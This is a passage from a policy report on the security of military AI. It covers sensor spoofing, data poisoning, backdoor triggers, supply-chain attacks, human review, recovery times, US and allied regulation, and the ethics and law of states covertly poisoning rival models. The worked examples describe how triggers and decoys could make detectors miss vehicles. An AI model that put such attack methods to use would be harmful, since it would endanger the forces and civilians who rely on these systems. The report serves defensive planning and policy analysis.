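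But the one-sensor rule is worse against decoys. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 5 percent of empty scenes, the one-sensor rule produces false alarms in 14 percent of them, compared with under 1 percent for the two-sensor rule. The failure chosen here is a missed launcher, so the one-sensor rule is better as long as the analysts can handle the alarms.

Zhang and colleagues favour combining sensors because a printed patch over a vehicle wouldn't fool radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. They also studied a case in which several sensors weren't enough. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona, even though nobody had attacked the car.

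In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified the woman at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly and that a majority vote would have failed too. They recommend that software keep tracking an object even when its label changes. Uber later made a similar change, and US accident investigators reported that it would have prevented the collision.

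The crash supports keeping an object's history more than it shows how often sensors fail together. In RAND's reading of the accident report, the software relied on individual sensors as detections came in, rather than really combining them.

RAND's confidence in combining sensors also needs updating. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attacks were limited to one kind of sensor at a time. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues cited efficient attacks on several kinds of input at once. They also warn that a model that uses several kinds of data may fail when an attacker alters only one of them, unless its builders have trained it to cope. These findings concern single models with several inputs, so they apply less directly to separate detectors whose answers the unit combines.

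### Defending the whole system

Lohn argues that the best protection will come from the system around the model, because nobody can reliably fix the model itself. His example is a sticker that makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. The sticker does harm only if the car then drives into a busy junction. The car could still avoid a crash if its software took into account that junctions usually have stop signs, that its laser sensors had detected crossing traffic, and that other cars were stopping. He says designers should assume that attackers will compromise some parts, and should prevent one failure from causing others.

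This argument is convincing, but it is easier to apply to cars than to surveillance. A car that gets conflicting information can usually slow down. The drone unit has no equally safe default, since ignoring a doubtful detection may mean missing a launcher, and pursuing every one would exhaust the analysts. The unit needs to decide in advance what to do when its sensors disagree. It might send the drone back for a second look from another angle, which would also make a printed pattern less likely to work.

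The design of the whole system affects which attack is best. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) represents a self-driving car as a set of states, such as keeping its lane, passing and slowing down. The attacker wants to make the car stop, knows how it moves between states, and has some chance of fooling the models it uses in each one.

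If the car tends to brake for hazards, one fake obstacle may be enough. If it tends to drive around them, the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. The camera could be equally easy to fool in both cars, so a test of the camera alone wouldn't reveal the difference. Choi and colleagues describe this as work in progress and haven't tested it on a real vehicle, but their reasoning is sound.

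An enemy can also exploit the second look. If the drone flies off to inspect every doubtful object, the enemy can put a decoy a few kilometres away and drive the launcher past while the drone is gone, even if the detector works perfectly. The unit could limit how long the drone may leave the road, or use a second drone for inspections.

### How much can analysts catch?

Many plans rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Checking the objects the AI reports is a reasonable safeguard against decoys, but it does almost nothing to help find a launcher the model missed.

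Suppose the vehicle-finder processes 20,000 images a day and marks objects in 400. An analyst who spends a minute on each needs 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the enemy uses decoys to raise the number to 4,000, an analyst with the same amount of time has 6 seconds for each one.

To catch missed launchers, the unit could also check 1 percent of the unmarked images at random, or about 200 a day. That adds more than three hours of work. If a hidden launcher appears in 10 unmarked images a day, the chance that at least one gets checked within a week is

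$$1 - 0.99^{70} \approx 0.51$$

The analyst still has to notice the launcher, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers a search task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. With a 30 percent miss rate, the chance of catching the launcher within a week falls to 39 percent. Trained analysts may do better, but real launchers would be much rarer than one image in a hundred.

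Trust in AI systems makes this worse. Investigators found that the Uber car's safety operator, whose job was to take over when the software failed, had been looking at a phone. The analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship similarly trusted a chatbot's answer that looked like finished intelligence.

A unit can improve human review without hiring more people by spot-checking images of places where launchers are likely to be, such as roads near depots. It can also slip in old images of real launchers and count how many the analysts find. Airports do this with fake images of weapons, which keeps screeners alert and measures their performance. Reviewers should also have some evidence that didn't pass through the same model, since otherwise they can only judge whether its answer looks plausible.

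### Noticing and recovering

Zhang and colleagues compare military AI to radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. Success depended heavily on how quickly a side noticed that a device no longer worked, withdrew it and replaced it. For AI, they estimate that once a countermeasure exists, installing it as a software update takes hours and training staff takes weeks.

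With the random checks described above, the unit would take about two weeks on average to find the hidden launcher. Suppose the builder needs two more weeks to retrain and test the model, and a courier brings updates to the air-gapped ground station once a month:

$$14 + 14 + 15 = 43 \text{ days}$$

The last 15 days are the average wait for the courier. A special delivery the next day would cut the total to 29 days. Faster retraining would help too, but arranging a special delivery is probably much easier.

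Until the fix arrives, the unit needs another way to watch the road. It could go back to an earlier version of the model, though that won't help if both versions came from the same backdoored original. It could also have analysts watch the live video during the most important hours of the day, but they will do this badly if they haven't practised.

The Air Force committee suggests testing monitoring by making a model fail through a simulated backdoor and checking whether the monitor detects the failure. This works best for attacks that lower performance generally. A monitor that tracks average accuracy is unlikely to detect one missed launcher, so the unit should include that case in the exercise and measure how long its people take to find it.

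Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon pay for support teams that can respond quickly to such problems. This is a strong recommendation because it doesn't depend on predicting the next attack. An enemy might paint a huge pattern if it would work for a year, but may not bother if the defender can retrain the model within days.

### Controls for each channel

The table lists controls for each of the five channels. It also lists what those controls are likely to miss, because a planner who lists only the controls can easily overestimate them.

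| Channel | Controls before use | Ways to notice an attack | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Different kinds of sensor; detectors that work at several image sizes; field tests with disguised vehicles | Sensors that disagree; objects whose labels keep changing; spot checks | A disguise that works on every sensor |
| Training data | Records of where each image came from; file hashes; tests with suspicious markings edited out | Errors that cluster around one marking or one labeller | Events staged for the army's own cameras |
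| Supply chain | Signed files; an inventory of components; file formats that can't run code; tests of the compressed model | A second model from another supplier; repeat tests after each update | A rare trigger planted by the original supplier |
| Material read in use | Limits on what the model can do; separate processing of each document; limits on passages from one publisher | Links from each claim to its source; checks against independent reports | A plausible forgery |
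| Outputs | Limits on who can ask questions; less precise confidence scores; no secrets in the training data | Records of unusual queries | Insiders, captured equipment and behaviour that the enemy can watch |

Secrecy about the model weakened attacks only a little in RAND's experiment, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the defender should weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of secrecy. The vehicle-finder's builder might therefore protect the model's parameters and training images carefully, but still share enough about the design for outside experts to test it.

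Such tests can't prove that a model is safe. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can bring the behaviour out. They still favour testing before use because it can remove the easier attacks, and some adversaries will give up if the remaining ones take too much effort.

### Setting priorities with poor numbers

A planner who gives a single probability for each attack will mostly be guessing. Ranges show the uncertainty, and they are sometimes enough to rank the attacks. The next table gives invented ranges for the launcher example. The last column is the product of the other three, and gives the expected number of days a year on which the unit would miss launchers.

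| Attack | Chance the enemy tries it this year | Chance it works | Days until the unit fixes it | Expected days of missed launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas cover or similar disguise | 90–100% | 20–60% | 5–20 | 0.9–12 |
| Printed pattern on the roof | 5–30% | 1–10% | 5–20 | 0.003–0.6 |
| Poisoned training images | 1–20% | 1–20% | 30–300 | 0.003–12 |
| Backdoor in the public vision model | 1–20% | 5–50% | 60–365 | 0.03–37 |
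| Break-in at the contractor or ground station | 10–60% | 5–40% | 10–200 | 0.05–48 |

The disguise ranks above the printed pattern even if the planner is too pessimistic about one and too optimistic about the other. More research on those two numbers wouldn't change the decision. The backdoor could be anything from a minor concern to one of the worst threats on the list, so better information about it would be valuable. (Multiplying three low guesses or three high ones exaggerates the range, since the planner is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction every time.)

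Small experiments can narrow some of the ranges. The unit could fit its own vehicles with covers and printed patterns, drive them under the drone, and count the detections. Published success rates are a weaker guide. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but could not reproduce some others, and suspected that researchers had picked out their best results.

For attacks that the unit can't test, it can turn the question around and ask how likely a successful attack would have to be for a control to be worth buying. If the control costs $c$, a successful attack does harm $h$, and the control removes a share $r$ of the risk, the break-even chance is

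$$q = \frac{c}{r\,h}$$

Suppose the unit values the harm from a successful backdoor at $50 million. Building a second detector from a different public model costs $500,000 a year and would halve the risk, so it is worth buying if the chance of a successful backdoor is above 2 percent a year. The ranges in the table put that chance between 0.05 and 10 percent, so reasonable planners could disagree about whether to buy it. Checking the publisher's signature costs perhaps $2,000 in staff time. Even if it removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worth doing if the chance is above 0.04 percent. The lowest estimate is higher than that, so the unit should check the signature whichever estimate it accepts.

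Planners should give more weight to controls that work against several attacks. Halving the time to notice and fix a problem halves the expected harm from every attack in the table. A second detector from a different supplier would also help with honest mistakes, which the unit will certainly face. Patch-finding software addresses only the attack with the lowest expected harm.

The unit will have to redo parts of this analysis when the system changes. A new base model alters the supply chain, and adding a language model that reads intelligence reports would open a channel that the original vehicle-finder didn't have.

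## What do governments now require of defence AI?

Governments have published plenty of advice on securing military AI, but few binding rules specific to it. In the United States, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors but set no deadline for them to take effect. For now, a single official usually decides whether a system is secure enough to use, relying largely on evidence from its builders. The requirements also address model theft and software tampering much better than physical attacks, such as painting a truck to fool an AI system.

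### Advice on training data

The main international guidance is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include defence contractors, but it is voluntary and nobody checks compliance. It covers training data and the supply chain in detail, and briefly discusses what a model's outputs can reveal.

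The agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and a permanent record of every change to a data set. They also suggest that customers require a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certificate a lot, because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned examples could honestly sign it. Test results for the supplier's filters would be better evidence, but the agencies ask for them only as an ideal.

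Some of the advice is doubtful. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but the 250-document study, published five months later, is strong evidence against relying on this. The guidance also says that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from ordinary drift, and abrupt ones from an attack. But a backdoor may cause no measurable change until somebody uses the trigger, and an army can deliberately mislead a model slowly by massing troops at a border every spring.

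The guidance is stricter about data collected by crawling the web. The agencies say that organisations that can't check such data properly shouldn't use it until there is a better way to establish trust. In December 2025, several of the same agencies published principles for AI in industrial control systems, which are also voluntary and supplement the data guidance.

### How the Pentagon approves an AI system

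Every Pentagon computer system needs authorisation before anyone uses it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply this binding rule to AI, but the guide is only advice, and each organisation chooses which of the suggested controls suit its system.

Suppose the builder of the drone vehicle-finder wants approval to use it. The computers that run the model need an authorisation, but the model doesn't need a separate one. The application includes the model as a component, with a list of the software it contains, a description of where it came from and how the builder trained it, and the results of scans and tests. An assessor reviews the application and a senior official decides. If a scan finds a serious flaw that the builder can't fix in time, the official can refuse, or approve the system with a written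 justification and a plan for dealing with the risk.

This process should catch malicious code in a model file. But a backdoored vision model could pass the scans and score well on tests, giving the official no reason to refuse it. The guide also says that authorising officials aren't responsible for a model's performance. If the model misses any truck with a white cross on its roof, that is both a performance failure and a security failure, and the testers and the security team could each assume that the other was checking for it.

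Adding a new model to an already authorised system typically needs no new authorisation, but the security team must still assess the model, and the official can require a full review.

The guide names attacks through all five channels, but its treatment of sensors is odd because it lists evasion among the threats to development computers. An enemy can evade detection by painting a truck, without touching those computers. The guide's advice on testing is better. It recommends tests against an opponent in realistic conditions, and monitoring that would detect attempts to flood a system with junk data.

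Part of the guide became compulsory in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction under which Pentagon organisations developing proprietary software may use only AI tools that were built to the guide's requirements and have formal approval. This rule covers AI that writes software, not AI that looks for missile launchers. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the instruction also requires risk assessments of all third-party and open-source software components, including for possible foreign influence. These assessments should make it harder for a package like torchtriton to enter Pentagon software unnoticed.

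The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also requires the department's operational test office to evaluate whether the weapons it oversees have passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", as quoted by the National Academies. This is the closest thing to a binding requirement to test against altered scenes, but it probably wouldn't apply to the vehicle-finder, which only draws boxes for an analyst.

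### What Congress has ordered

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two main sections on AI security. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address malicious model files, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. The list isn't exhaustive, but it omits altered scenes and poisoned training data. The section places no duties directly on suppliers.

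The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers insiders, data poisoning, theft and "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems". The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules so that AI contractors have to follow the framework. It's unclear whether the framework covers attacks through the sensor channel, because an enemy who paints his own truck to fool an AI system isn't obviously tampering with the system itself.

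Section 1513 sets no deadline for either the framework or the rule change. Until the Pentagon writes them, nobody can say what evidence a supplier must give under this law, who will check it or what the penalty will be. The Secretary of Defense must also weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

Congress wanted the framework to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which contractors show that they protect government information. The second phase of CMMC, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the Pentagon suspended that phase in July while it looked for ways to reduce the burden. The suspension puts the most obvious way to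 have outsiders check AI suppliers on hold.

The law called for a progress report on section 1513 by mid-June and the findings of a wider review of AI security by 31 August. Both go to congressional committees and needn't be public, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the work has got. A separate framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements, is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025).

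The Pentagon has moved further on a different AI requirement. In October 2026 it issued standard contract terms on "unbiased AI", described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output may break the rules, and the department can treat a failure to correct the problem as a breach of contract. These terms implement a presidential order from July 2025, while section 1513 is less than a year old, so the difference in progress doesn't necessarily mean the department has neglected security.

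A Senate bill introduced in September would require companies with, or seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts to report theft, sabotage or manipulation of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. They would have to report within 72 hours if the risk to national security is acute. A small firm below the contract threshold would be exempt, even if it built the vehicle-finder.

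The House version of the next authorisation act would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Even if the reports stayed secret, Pentagon planners could base their estimates on better information than public catalogues provide. Congress had not settled the final act by mid-November, and the midterm elections had made its future less certain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

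| Document | Is it binding? | Channels it clearly covers | Supplier's evidence | Who checks | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint data guidance, 2025 | No | Training data, supply chain, some of outputs | A suggested certificate | The customer, if anyone | Nothing |
| Pentagon AI guide, 2025 | Mostly advice on a binding authorisation rule | All five by name, sensors weakly | Component list, origins, scans, tests | Assessor and authorising official | Refusal, conditions or accepted risk |
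| Section 1512 | On the Pentagon | Supply chain, material read, outputs | None specified | Congress, through a report | None specified |
| Section 1513 | On the Pentagon now, on contractors later | Training data, supply chain, theft | Not yet written | Not yet written | Not yet written |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Yes, for weapons | Sensors, through realistic tests | Test results | Operational test office | Senior officials can withhold approval of some weapons |

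### GARD and SABER

Rules that require testing need good tests. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Its most useful public results are tools for other researchers. Armory is a test bed that runs different attacks and defences under the same conditions. APRICOT is a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places, which lets researchers test a defence without printing their own patches. GARD also supported a widely used software library of attacks and defences that IBM had started.

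DARPA said in 2024 that it was passing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The best defences were still only partly effective that year, and the programme did not produce the general guarantee its name suggests.

Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), has a more practical aim. DARPA wants a team of friendly attackers to test the AI in ground and air vehicles that armed forces might use within one to three years. The team would try poisoned data, physical patches and model stealing against complete systems. Public descriptions of SABER give its goals but no findings, and results for real weapons will probably stay secret.

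Ordinary testers depend on teams like SABER's to find threats. The National Academies committee says that testers can look for the threats such a team has found, if they are detectable. Passing a SABER test would therefore be good evidence that a vehicle resists the attacks the team tried, but weak evidence that its supplier planted nothing in it.

### Other countries

The United Kingdom's defence ministry must follow JSP 936, a directive published in November 2024. It is broader than the American guide, covering ethics, safety and legal responsibility as well as security. Projects must assess their risks, name the people responsible and keep testing throughout a system's life. The directive applies to suppliers mainly through their contracts. Britain's separate code of practice for AI cyber security, from January 2025, is voluntary.

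Australia helped write the joint data guidance, but its 2024 policy on government agencies' use of AI exempts the defence portfolio. In an essay on The Forge, a website run by the Australian Department of Defence, Shaza Arif recommends including attacks on AI in war games and using independent kinds of sensor. Arif also points out that having a person check every answer gives up some of the speed that made AI attractive. The essay is Arif's own view, not Australian policy.

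NATO can't regulate suppliers the way its members can. Its 2021 AI strategy says allies must try to protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage, and the 2024 revision proposes a network for testing AI across the alliance. Neither document specifies what evidence companies should provide.

Little is public about what China requires of its own military AI, but its officers and defence researchers write about the technology's weaknesses. Sam Bresnick reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for CSET in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried about poor military data, vulnerable sensors and networks, and whether commanders could trust AI systems' outputs. This is decent evidence that Chinese specialists recognise many of the same problems as American ones, but not of official policy, and the articles date from 2017 to 2022.

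### The case that delay is a security risk

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for deploying new commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, which could include most of those in the tailoring guide. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a more cautious Biden administration policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing adoption.

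With drone defences, speed can be the safer choice. A base that waits a year for a drone detector is exposed to drones throughout that year, while an enemy might never attack the detector's model. In an autumn 2026 memo, the Pentagon told officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test data and record their reasons for any refusal, according to a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the memo on 10 November.

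Slow approval creates other risks. It keeps older models in service, which gives an enemy more time to study them. Staff who can't get an approved tool may also use an unapproved one, a risk that section 1512 requires the Pentagon to assess.

Whether a particular test is worth the wait depends on how much it finds. Let $p$ be the chance that a new model has a serious flaw, $r$ the chance that the test catches it, $h$ the harm if nobody does, $d$ the days the test takes and $b$ the loss from each day of delay. The test is worthwhile if

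$$p\,r\,h > b\,d$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 2 percent and $h$ is $50 million. A ten-day test that catches half of all serious flaws is then worth doing if each day's delay costs less than $50,000. For a ten-day review that catches only 1 percent of them, the limit is $1,000 a day. A scan for software flaws could easily be that poor at finding a backdoor in the weights, so people who want faster approval have a good case against some existing checks.

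### The case that testing is being outrun

Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”*, argue that the department is trying to remove virtually all the usual controls on new technology. That goes too far. NSPM-11 requires testing for security and reliability, and contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The September software instruction added controls as well. (A contract clause can punish a supplier for a backdoor, though, but can't help anyone find it.)

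The critics have a stronger case about timing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that monthly AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, and that he expected three-quarters of the department to be using AI by the end of the year (Military Times, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). The framework for assessing models isn't due until a year after that remark. If the department does adopt new models within 30 days, it could go through several generations of them before then.

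In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. NSPM-11 then required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, so the duty to test weapons against an adversary may have been changed or removed.

Reusing test results is sensible for a radio or gun mount that hasn't changed, but riskier for a model, because retraining can alter its behaviour while the rest of the system stays the same. The counter-drone memo allows a weapons safety review to be repeated only after a material change that creates a new risk. Officials should treat new weights as such a change until a test shows otherwise.

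Some officials want to rely more on performance in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity under Project Agincourt, its effort to adopt autonomous weapons faster. This would show much better than paperwork whether a drone can cope with dust or jamming. But an enemy with a secret trigger has strong reason not to use it during an American exercise, so American testers have to play the enemy and try to trigger the system themselves.

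The Pentagon could approve a model quickly for limited use while a red team keeps testing it. The counter-drone memo already allows conditional and time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is manageable. Such approvals would work only if officials were willing to let them expire, which will be hard once thousands of people depend on the tool.

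## Should states use such attacks, and what would they do to escalation?

States have the strongest case for using these attacks in narrow deception of an enemy's military systems during wartime, and the weakest for poisoning data that allies and civilians also use. It is harder to judge whether such attacks would make a crisis more dangerous, because the main studies rely on expert opinion and imagined scenarios.

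This debate matters to defenders too, because if American officials conclude that poisoning a rival's models is cheap and useful, officials in Beijing and Moscow can reason the same way. Planners should then treat an attempt as more likely. The idea already has some support in Washington. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, urge the US military to pursue "analytic superiority", which they define to include degrading an adversary's ability to build and use models. Goldman is a cyber strategist at the NSA.

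A state might plant a backdoor in peacetime as a precaution, and the trigger might then appear during a crisis, when leaders on both sides may never have heard of the operation.

### The case for covert poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should corrupt the data that Chinese and Russian military models learn from. He proposes doing this through covert action, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress but keeps the government's role hidden from everyone else. His article appeared on Articles of War, a website about the law of war run from West Point.

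Conti argues that poisoning takes few resources but forces the victim to spend heavily on finding it. An agent inside a foreign laboratory or contractor could corrupt the data in a way that would be nearly impossible to trace. An army that stops trusting its targeting software may go back to slower human methods.

An attacker would find it difficult to get all these advantages at once. The cheap method is to put bad examples in public data and hope that the right builder collects them, which gives the attacker little control and a low chance of success. Conti thinks a recruited engineer would be the most likely to succeed, but he calls this the hardest and riskiest method. If the enemy caught the engineer, the operation would no longer be deniable.

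Secrecy also conflicts with the aim of shaking the enemy's confidence. The enemy has no reason to distrust a backdoored model before the trigger appears. Once the failures are obvious, the enemy will look for a cause and may find the backdoor.

A secret backdoor can't deter anyone for much the same reason. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which states would answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Such a threat works only if the rival knows about it. But a government that described a particular backdoor to prove it was serious would tell the rival what to fix.

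Conti says poisoning may make errors more likely, but he rejects the claim that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification." He expects retaliation, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

### The case for restraint

Lohn accepts in his 2020 primer that the United States could use these attacks effectively, and that they might discourage adversaries from fielding worrying AI weapons. But he argues that the benefits often don't outweigh the drawbacks. The United States is among the countries best placed to gain from AI, so it is also among those with the most to lose if the technology is vulnerable. He suggests that it lead by example. Even if states ignored a norm against attacking military AI in wartime, clearer rules might protect civilian systems and critical infrastructure.

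He adds that restraint may help the government win over AI specialists it wants to recruit. Conti's plan would probably alienate them, because it proposes exploiting the global movement of AI talent, including the many Chinese doctoral students in the United States. Researchers who learned of this would have reason to distrust their colleagues and the government.

The argument about dependence has become stronger since 2020 because the US military now uses AI far more, but dependence is mainly a reason to invest in defence. It favours restraint only if American restraint influences other countries, or if American attacks would teach them something new. Lohn himself says adversaries will make their own decisions.

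In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) expects attacks on military AI to appeal to weaker states and non-state groups as a cheap way to challenge richer opponents. A group with no AI of its own has little reason to hold back, because it loses nothing if everyone's AI becomes less reliable.

A norm against tampering with public data seems more promising than a general ban. Because anyone can inspect a public data set, independent researchers would sometimes catch a violation, although they might not learn who was responsible. A general ban would also cover a rival's classified training data, where outsiders could not check whether states were complying.

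### Who else would learn from the poison?

Suppose an agency wants enemy drones to ignore its trucks. It adds poisoned photographs to a public collection of overhead images so that models trained on the collection will miss any truck with a white cross on its roof. The enemy's developers train their models on these images, but so do two allied armies and a company whose software finds stranded vehicles after floods.

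If the enemy discovers the trigger, it can paint white crosses on its own trucks and drive them past the allies' drones. The agency could warn the allies, but each warning makes a leak more likely. The agency would also have to keep its own country's contractors away from the collection without explaining why.

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the main difference between poisoning and traditional sabotage is how far the effects spread to civilians. Bad petrol in an armoured vehicle has limited effects on civilians, but poisoned data rarely stays in one military system because armed forces and civilians share and reuse data sets. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco similarly warn, in an article that Homeland Security News Wire republished, that a military that intends only to fool a targeting system may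 cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation.

Poison that reaches only the intended model can still kill the wrong people. Suppose the enemy's software examines 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, and poisoning raises the share that it labels as military from 1 to 3 percent. If the enemy's operators wrongly approve a strike on one in ten of the extra vehicles, the number of additional strikes on civilians per day is

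$$1{,}000 \times (0.03 - 0.01) \times 0.1 = 2$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why making a targeting model generally worse is a reckless way to weaken an enemy. It might make the attacker's own troops safer while putting nearby civilians in much more danger. Conti recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Such triggers are technically plausible, since the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained almost never misbehaved without their trigger. A narrow trigger would help with the targeting model, but other people's models could still learn it.

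### What the law of war covers

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law calls distinction the basic rule governing attacks. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

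A planner applying these rules to poisoning has to estimate the harm in advance. With a bomb, the planner knows roughly where it will land and can check what is nearby. Someone who poisons a public collection doesn't know which models will be trained on it or what people will use them for, so any estimate of civilian harm will be little more than a guess. The harm from an attack through an agent at one weapons laboratory is easier to estimate.

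The kind of error a backdoor causes also matters. Armies may lawfully deceive each other with camouflage and decoys, and a backdoor that makes software overlook a tank seems fairly similar. But they may not kill or capture enemies by pretending to have protected status, for example by putting a red cross on an armoured vehicle. A backdoor that makes enemy software label a tank as an ambulance is much closer to this, though it is unclear how the rule applies when only a machine is deceived. If the enemy discovered the backdoor, its operators would have reason to doubt the software when it recognised a real ambulance.

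When a deceived weapon hits civilians, lawyers have to decide who counts as the attacker. Jonathan Kwik addresses this in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, whose title refers to glasses that make a model misclassify what it sees. The army using the weapon normally has the attacker's duties, but Kwik proposes that these can pass to whoever made the countermeasure that deceived the weapon, depending on the harm that person could foresee.

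On that test, a soldier who wears a pattern to avoid detection would probably not be the attacker, but someone who plants a backdoor that redirects missiles towards a hospital probably would be. It is harder to say for a soldier who wears the pattern in a crowd, where the weapon may select a bystander instead. Tampering alone doesn't relieve the army that fired the weapon of responsibility, especially if it kept using a model it knew was unreliable.

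Most of this law applies only once an armed conflict has begun, whereas poisoning has to happen before the builder trains the model, often in peacetime. White accepts that the law can deal with a poisoned system that malfunctions during a war, and that poisoning during a war may itself count as an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to cause injury. He sees a gap in the law in the years before a war. Human rights law may restrict some peacetime poisoning but leaves much of it unrestricted.

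Conti proposes applying distinction, proportionality and necessity as policy even where the law doesn't require them. White appeals to the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on war under which people remain protected by the principles of humanity and public conscience in cases the treaties don't cover. He concedes that lawyers usually apply the clause only to armed conflict and that it doesn't supply detailed rules. Neither proposal would give a foreign government much assurance, because that government would have to trust secret planners to apply their own standards.

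### Sabotage or an ordinary fault?

A government that suspects an attack first has to rule out an ordinary fault. Suppose a surveillance model misses a convoy on the very night that a rival moves its missile launchers. Officials judge that such a well-timed failure is 20 times as likely if the rival sabotaged the model as it is if the model simply made a mistake. Bayes' rule combines this evidence $E$ with what they believed beforehand:

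$$\frac{P(\text{sabotage} \mid E)}{P(\text{fault} \mid E)} = 20 \times \frac{P(\text{sabotage})}{P(\text{fault})}$$

If officials previously thought that one serious failure in 200 was sabotage, the chance that this one was sabotage is now about 9 percent. If a tense crisis had already led them to think that one in ten was sabotage, the chance is about 69 percent. The evidence is the same in both cases, and there is hardly any public data to show which starting belief is right. A force that uses hundreds of models will also see some well-timed failures by chance, and officials will remember those more than the others.

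Technical investigation may not establish whether an attack took place or who was responsible. If testers find that the model misses every truck with a white stripe, an enemy may have planted the weakness, or the model may have learned an accidental shortcut like the natural Trojans in the TrojAI study. Even a clearly poisoned photograph doesn't reveal who posted it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the spread of these techniques to non-state groups as a further obstacle to identifying the attacker.

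Officials might then blame a rival for an accidental fault and retaliate. Or they might mistake sabotage for an accidental fault, retrain the model on more images and put it back in service, even though the backdoor came from a base model they never replaced.

An apparently ordinary error nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship, which would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, according to The Maritime Executive. If the boarding party had found no nuclear components, China might reasonably have doubted that a chatbot was to blame. American officials might have wondered whether somebody had planted the false information, and neither government could easily have proved its case to the other.

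### What experts expect in a crisis

Researchers who study escalation often ask how an attack would affect strategic stability. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict.

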